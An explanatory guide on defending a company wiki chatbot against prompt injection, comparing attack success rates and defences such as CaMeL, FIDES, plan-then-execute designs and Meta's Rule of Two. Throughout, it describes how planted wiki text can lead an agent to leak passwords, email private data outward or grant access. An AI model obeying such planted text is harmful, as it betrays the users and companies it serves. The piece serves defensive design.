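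A low attack success rate in one setting is also weak evidence of a low rate in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards around the model cut the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

Safeguards have helped more in other tests. For Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser, they reduced attackers' success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A company running the same model in its own Slack bot may not get those safeguards, so it should check which figure applies. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based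 prompt injection*.

The published descriptions of these tests cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, but not retrieval from a company wiki. The tool-use tests are probably the closest match for a bot that receives wiki passages as tool output. A bot that puts passages in the system prompt, as AWS's service does, could do much worse, because Kaya and colleagues found that models obeyed planted text more often there. A builder can test a bot by adding a harmless instruction to the marked test pages suggested earlier and seeing whether the bot obeys it.

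Even the optimists don't expect attack success rates to reach zero everywhere. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article by The Decoder. Schneier on Security describes prevention as impossible in general, but says it has improved greatly in specific cases.

### One page, many readings

A success rate per attempt can understate the risk from a planted page, because the page stays in the wiki and the bot may read it hundreds of times. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 readings would be about 63% at 1% per reading, and about 19% at Astra's 0.21%, using the earlier formula for repeated searches.

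Readings of the same page are not independent, though, because the model sees the same planted text each time, often with the same neighbouring passages and a similar question. If it ignored the instruction once, it will probably ignore it again. At the extreme, an average rate of 1% could mean that the model always obeys one planted page in 100 and never obeys the rest. A randomly chosen planted page would then have the same 1% chance of success after 100 readings as after one.

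The truth is usually somewhere in between. If the chance p of obeying in a single reading varies from page to page, the chance of at least one success in n readings of a randomly chosen page is the average over pages:

P(obeyed at least once) = E[ 1 − (1 − p)^n ]

If half of all planted pages never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1% per reading. But the chance of at least one success in 100 readings of a randomly chosen page is about 43%, compared with 63% if every page worked 1% of the time.

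Real tests show the same pattern. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Repeated readings of one unchanged page, which these tests did not measure, would probably be even more alike.

The attacker can reduce this dependence by editing the page. They can ask the bot a question, check the reply, and reword the planted text if the bot ignored it. This is a slow, manual form of the loop that Nasr and colleagues automated. The page's edit history would record each change, so a company could look for pages that somebody keeps rewording. When the company switches to a new model, that model may also obey old planted text that the previous one ignored.

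### Plausible false facts

None of these methods identifies a plausible false statement, such as the false approval address described earlier. Spotlighting and LLMON mark the address as material to read, which is how the bot is meant to use it. The address also contains no instruction for a classifier to find or for the instruction hierarchy to overrule.

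## Limiting what retrieved text can make the bot do

If the attacker's page gets past every marker and classifier and the model obeys it, the damage depends on what the software around the model allows. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that an attacker with a planted instruction can make an agent do anything it can do for a user. A builder who accepts this rule will worry less about how often the staging bot is fooled and more about what it could do when that happens.

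In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they look for more limited agents that can.

### Before the bot searches

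The easiest control is to keep the attacker's page out of the search. Limiting the bot to a few spaces helps, but employees then get no answers from the rest of the wiki. A compromise is to let the bot answer questions from the whole wiki but take procedures only from approved pages.

The company could also have each page's owner review edits before the bot uses them. Until the owner accepted an edit, the bot would keep using the last approved version, so the attacker's change would be visible on the wiki but not to the bot. If employees make 400 edits a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 13 hours a day. Reviewing ten procedure pages with five edits a week between them would take only ten minutes a week, so review suits procedures much better than the whole wiki. Review also delays honest corrections, and the bot will keep repeating an outdated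 procedure until the owner accepts the correction.

The software should store the names of a page's editors with each passage, whether or not anyone reviews the edits, so that later checks can use them to decide how far to trust the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planted instructions unlikely in the internal knowledge base that a furniture shop's chatbot searches, partly because the company could presumably find the employee responsible. The risk of being identified deters dishonest employees, but it doesn't deter someone using a stolen account, because the edits carry the account owner's name.

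#### Keeping access decisions away from the model

The software should also check permissions before any text reaches the model. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate of ordinary software between an assistant and its documents. For each document, the gate checks a label listing the roles that may read it. For sensitive documents, it also checks that the person asking has an authorised relationship with the document's subject, as a doctor has with a patient. The gate refuses access unless every check passes, and it doesn't process the text of the request, so no wording can make it release more.

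The researchers tested the gate on a fictional clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, and it made the right decision for all 2,520 combinations. This only confirms that the code works, because the same rules defined the right decisions. In a more informative test, language models wrote the labels. Seven model configurations assigned the correct sensitivity level to 78 to 86% of the documents, but the correct list of roles to only 23 to 80%. When each configuration labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between attempts.

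Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents don't determine who should receive it. A wiki page's text likewise can't prove that the database team has approved it. Someone with authority has to record the approval where the page's editors can't change it.

The researchers assumed that everyone acted in good faith, so they didn't test the gate against attackers. The gate also wouldn't prevent the theft of the staging password described earlier, because the database engineer is allowed to read both the restricted page and the attacker's page.

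### Fixing the plan before reading

In a read-then-act bot, any passage the bot reads can change its next action. In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of tool calls after reading only the user's request, and the software then runs the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps: read the calendar, then send an email to John Doe's address. An instruction that an attacker plants in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email in any way the attacker likes.

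A fixed list of tools can also be too permissive. In another of their examples, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The plan has to specify the important details of each tool call as well as which tool to use.

#### Two models with different jobs

In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter dual-model design. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores anything the quarantined model extracts, such as an address, in a variable. The privileged model can use the variable's name in a tool call, and the software fills in the value when it makes the call.

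The privileged model therefore never reads the attacker's instruction. But if it plans to send the approval request to whatever address the quarantined model finds, and that address comes from the attacker's page, the request will still go to the attacker. To prevent this, the software has to track where the address came from.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds this tracking to the dual-model design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short Python program. A special interpreter runs the program, records the sources of every value and checks each tool call against security policies. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

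*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps more of the ordinary loop by letting the planning model choose its actions one at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software hides the text in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the text itself, but the software then treats the whole conversation as untrusted.

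Each value carries labels for who may read it and who could have written it. When the bot combines two values x and y, the labels combine as follows:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

When the bot combines two sources, it can show the result only to people allowed to read both, and anyone who could write to either source may have influenced it. For example, if the bot combines the open page on staging access with the restricted page containing the password, only the 20 people on the database team are allowed to read the result, but 3,000 people could have influenced it.

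Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Neither rule depends on the model detecting an attack. Together they are more flexible than the earlier rule about which pages a bot may combine, because the database engineer can get one answer based on both pages, as long as it stays in her private chat.

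#### Wrong labels

These checks work only if the labels are correct. Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. If a builder connected the wiki search without a label, the software would therefore treat the attacker's page as trusted, just like the database team's.

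A careful builder could also choose the wrong label. In its work with the code-hosting site GitHub, Microsoft labels files from private repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. This may be reasonable for a repository with a few known contributors, but a builder who applied the same rule to a company wiki would mark every internal page as trusted. The 3,000 employees who can edit those pages could then influence any action the bot takes.

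Labelling the whole wiki as untrusted has a drawback too. Once the planner reads an untrusted passage, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the passage. A wiki bot normally starts by searching the wiki, so it would lose its most useful tools at the first step. Hiding the passages in variables avoids this, but the planner then has to work without reading them.

#### Security and completed tasks

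Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 ordinary tasks, such as sending messages and paying bills, and face 629 test cases with planted attacks. The table combines results from two papers. The percentages in the first three rows are averages over the benchmark's four environments.

| Design | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
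|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | Costa and colleagues | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary loop with label checks | Costa and colleagues | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | Costa and colleagues | 0 | 50% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | 24 of 629 | 61% |
| SecureClaw | *SecureClaw* | 4 of 629 | 61% |

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and left out successful attacks that they judged harmless or wrongly scored. In their middle row, adding checks to an ordinary loop stopped the attacks but halved the number of completed tasks. FIDES recovered some of that loss by hiding text in variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES beat the checked loop by 16 percentage points, compared with eight for GPT-4o.

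*SecureClaw* (2026) introduces a competing system, and its researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run it, so CaMeL may be able to do better than 30%. Peters-Gill and colleagues have no competing system to promote, though one of them also worked on CaMeL. They tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a lead agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Adding CaMeL to every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

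Stronger models may lose less because the privileged model has the hard task of writing a program to handle a tool's results before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add an exact description of each tool's output format. A company has to do this only once for its ticket system, but wiki pages have no fixed format, so the program has to pass them to the quarantined model.

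Despite the zeros in the table, an attacker can also get past these designs by planting false facts, which they are worse at stopping than planted commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on without changing what it is trying to do. The attacks succeeded in 40.7% of trials against plan-then-execute and 23.1% against CaMeL in its normal mode.

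### Controls at the exit

A builder can add final checks where data leaves the system. The bot's software can remove links to outside addresses from replies and refuse to load images automatically. Microsoft suggests treating any site that isn't on an approved list as a public channel, so that a link to such a site containing private data counts as publishing the data.

An approved list should name particular pages rather than whole sites where possible, because attackers have collected data through well-known sites that hosted other people's forms. The software should also stop the bot from adding its own text to an approved address. Even with fixed addresses, a bot that may open any of 26 pages on an attacker's site, one for each letter, can spell out a password by opening them in the right order. Every page on the list should therefore be on a site whose logs no attacker can read.

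Restricting the bot's credentials limits the remaining damage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised. Instead of an administrator's account, the staging bot could have two narrow credentials: one that only opens tickets in the database team's queue, and another that only adds people to the staging group after the ticket system has recorded an approval. A planted order to grant access to the live database would then fail even if the model obeyed it.

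### Meta's Rule of Two

A small team may not have time to label every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

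Meta's rule resembles Willison's list of three conditions for data theft, which inspired it. But the rule's third property also includes changing things, so the rule applies to an instruction that adds the attacker's account to a group without stealing any data.

The staging bot has all three properties. The company could remove one of them in several ways:

| What the company removes | How the bot would work | What employees lose |
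|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only pages by approved authors | Answers from the rest of the wiki |
| Sensitive access | It searches open pages and has no control over real access groups | Help with restricted pages and access requests |
| Unsupervised changes and communication | It reads everything, but a person approves each change or outgoing message | Speed |

An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The staging bot could look up a supplier's public documentation first, then lose its web tool before it searches restricted pages. If it read the restricted pages first, it could send their contents out while looking up the documentation.

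The rule's weakness is that it treats each property as either present or absent. A wiki page with 12 editors is safer than one with 3,000, but either could contain text from an attacker. The rule doesn't settle when a source is trustworthy enough, so someone has to decide. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give false answers.

### The staging request, line by line

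Combining these controls shows how much a planted page can still do. Suppose the employee tells the bot, "Get me access to the staging database and explain how it works." The privileged model reads her request and the descriptions of the available tools, which name the staging group. Before it reads any wiki text, it writes this program:

```
1  passages = search_wiki("staging database access")
2  summary  = reader("Summarise the procedure", passages)
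3  manager  = staff_directory.manager_of(employee)
4  ticket   = open_ticket("database team", text = summary)
5  approved = ask(manager, employee, "staging readers")
6  if approved: add_to_group(employee, "staging readers")
7  reply(employee, text = summary)
```

Here, "reader" is the quarantined model, and the search returns the attacker's page along with four honest passages.

| Line | What the attacker's page can change | What it can't change |
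|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of the five passages | The search query |
| 2 | Anything in the summary | The next action, because the reader has no tools |
| 3 | Nothing | The manager, who comes from the staff directory |
| 4 | The text of the ticket | The team that receives it |
| 5 | Nothing | The manager, employee or group in the approval request |
| 6 | Nothing | Who joins the group, or the need for approval |
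| 7 | The content of the answer | Who receives it |

The same page might have made a read-then-act bot add the attacker's account to the group or send data to an outside server. Here, it can only change the text the bot writes, by leaving out a step, inserting a false approval address, or making the summary useless. The bot won't email the attacker, but the employee may still be misled into doing so herself.

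The labels matter if the employee works on the database team, because the search may return the restricted page with the password. A planted instruction could make the reader include the password in the summary. At line 4, the software would refuse to create the ticket because only 20 people may read the summary and many more can open the ticket. At line 7, the reply would pass the check because the employee is allowed to know the password. The rule against outside links and images would then have to stop the password from leaving her screen.

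The result also depends on what the privileged model writes. If the tool descriptions didn't name the group, the model might have had the reader find the name in the passages and used the answer at line 6. The order of the steps would still be fixed, but the attacker could choose the group. A policy requiring the group to come from a trusted source would block this. It would also block the request when the page was correct, because the software checks who could have written the text, not whether it is accurate.

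#### When the summary reaches another agent

This protection can fail if the company uses several agents. Suppose a separate agent posts the bot's replies in Slack, and the staging bot calls it with the message "Send this to the employee", followed by the summary. The Slack agent's own privileged model treats the whole message as its user's request, so the attacker's text in the summary reaches a model that can choose actions.

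Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent that sent messages received the planted text as part of its instructions, and it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

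Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions, so the second agent receives the summary as a variable that its privileged model can't read. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The agents ran without security policies, so these figures show only that CaMeL kept planted commands from changing the agents' actions. They don't show that it would have kept private data out of a message the agents had planned to send.

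### The honest runbook

Suppose the database team adds a step to its runbook that requires the bot to check, before anyone joins the staging group, that they have completed a data-protection course. The program above would skip this check because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the page. The design therefore ignores legitimate changes to the procedure as well as malicious ones.

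If the privileged model reads the runbook before planning, the bot loses its protection, because whoever edited the page can influence the plan. In FIDES, opening the page makes the conversation untrusted, and the label check then blocks the bot from adding anybody to the group.

AgentDojo has tasks like this, and Costa and colleagues found that FIDES blocked many of them. In several banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment. The researchers classified about 20 of the 97 tasks as ones where the right actions depended on what the agent read. Such tasks made up 5% of the office environment but over 40% of the banking and Slack environments.

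A company that wants its bot to take steps from a wiki page has to relax the separation somewhere.

#### Approved runbooks

The company could treat certain pages as trusted. When the database team approves a version of the runbook, software can digitally sign the exact text with a key that the wiki's editors don't have. The bot's software checks the signature before the privileged model reads the page. If an attacker has changed even one character, the check fails, and the bot can describe the page to employees but can't act on it.

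The signature shows only that someone approved the text, and an approver may miss a bad line in a long edit. An attacker could also restore an old version whose signature is still valid, such as one naming a group that has since gained access to the live database. Each approval therefore needs an expiry date, and the software must reject versions that have been replaced. The runbook also must not send the bot to an unsigned page for its next step.

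#### A fixed menu of actions

Alternatively, programmers could write each procedure in advance and let the model only choose among them. In the strictest version, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model matches the employee's request to an action and never reads the results, so a planted page can't influence it. But this leaves most of the work to programmers, and the bot can't carry out a procedure they haven't written.

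FIDES allows a looser version, in which the quarantined model processes the page but may output only yes or no, or a choice from a list. For the new runbook, the privileged model could query the quarantined model about whether the page requires the data-protection course, and include the check if the output is yes. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice from eight options carries at most three, which is too little for an attacker to write a new command.

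The attacker can still make the bot choose the wrong action. The attacker's page could remove the course check by making the quarantined model answer no. If the menu included an action that deletes the staging database, a planted page might cause the bot to select it. The company should therefore judge the menu by its most dangerous action and add checks that a wiki page can't turn off.

#### A person confirming each step

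The bot could also read the page freely, propose each step and wait for a person to approve it. This would work with any runbook from the first day, but the protection is weaker because reviewers get tired and a planted step may look like routine work.

The table compares the time each method would take at a company with 300 runbooks. All the numbers are invented.

| Method | Work involved | Time in the first year | What a planted page can still do |
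|---|---|---|---|
| Approved runbooks | Four changes per runbook, 15 minutes to review each | 300 hours | Change the bot's actions only if an approver accepts a bad edit |
| Fixed menu | Six hours to program and test each procedure | 1,800 hours | Make the bot choose the wrong item, if the model reads pages |
| Confirmation | 20 requests a day with eight steps each, 15 seconds per step, 240 working days | 160 hours | Propose a harmful step that looks normal |

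Confirmation takes the least time in this example, but its total time rises with every request, while the time for the other two depends mainly on the number of procedures. At 40 requests a day, confirmation would take longer than reviewing the runbooks. A company could also program only the five procedures that change permissions, which would take 30 hours, and let the bot describe the other 295 without carrying them out.

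### Do these limits make the bot too weak?

The case against these designs is that people buy agents to handle work nobody has planned. A bot that can't adapt its actions to what it reads is close to an ordinary script, which the company could have written without a language model.

The test results give this view some support, since few employees would keep using a bot that lost as much ability as FIDES with GPT-4o did on AgentDojo. AgentDojo may understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark with less predictable tasks. These tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An unprotected GPT-4o agent completed around half the tasks on each benchmark while under attack. With defences, most GPT-4o agents still completed more than half on AgentDojo, but all of them scored well below the unprotected agent on AgentDyn.

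Critics can also argue that better models make the restrictions unnecessary. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On that evidence, a company that adds the restrictions would have a bot that completes fewer tasks in order to prevent attacks that already fail.

That last argument relies on a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against reading the result as general resistance, because attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model in a large test. A company can't know in advance which page will contain the attack that works, but if the bot follows a fixed plan, even a successful instruction can't add an action to it.

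The objection about lost ability is stronger, but it applies to some bots more than others. An agent that fixes unfamiliar software faults may need to read a page before it can choose any action. Employees mostly ask a wiki bot questions, which it can answer with search alone. Microsoft itself tells developers they don't need FIDES when an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. The staging bot could therefore read the whole wiki to answer questions, with outside links and images blocked, and follow a fixed program only when asked to change who has access.
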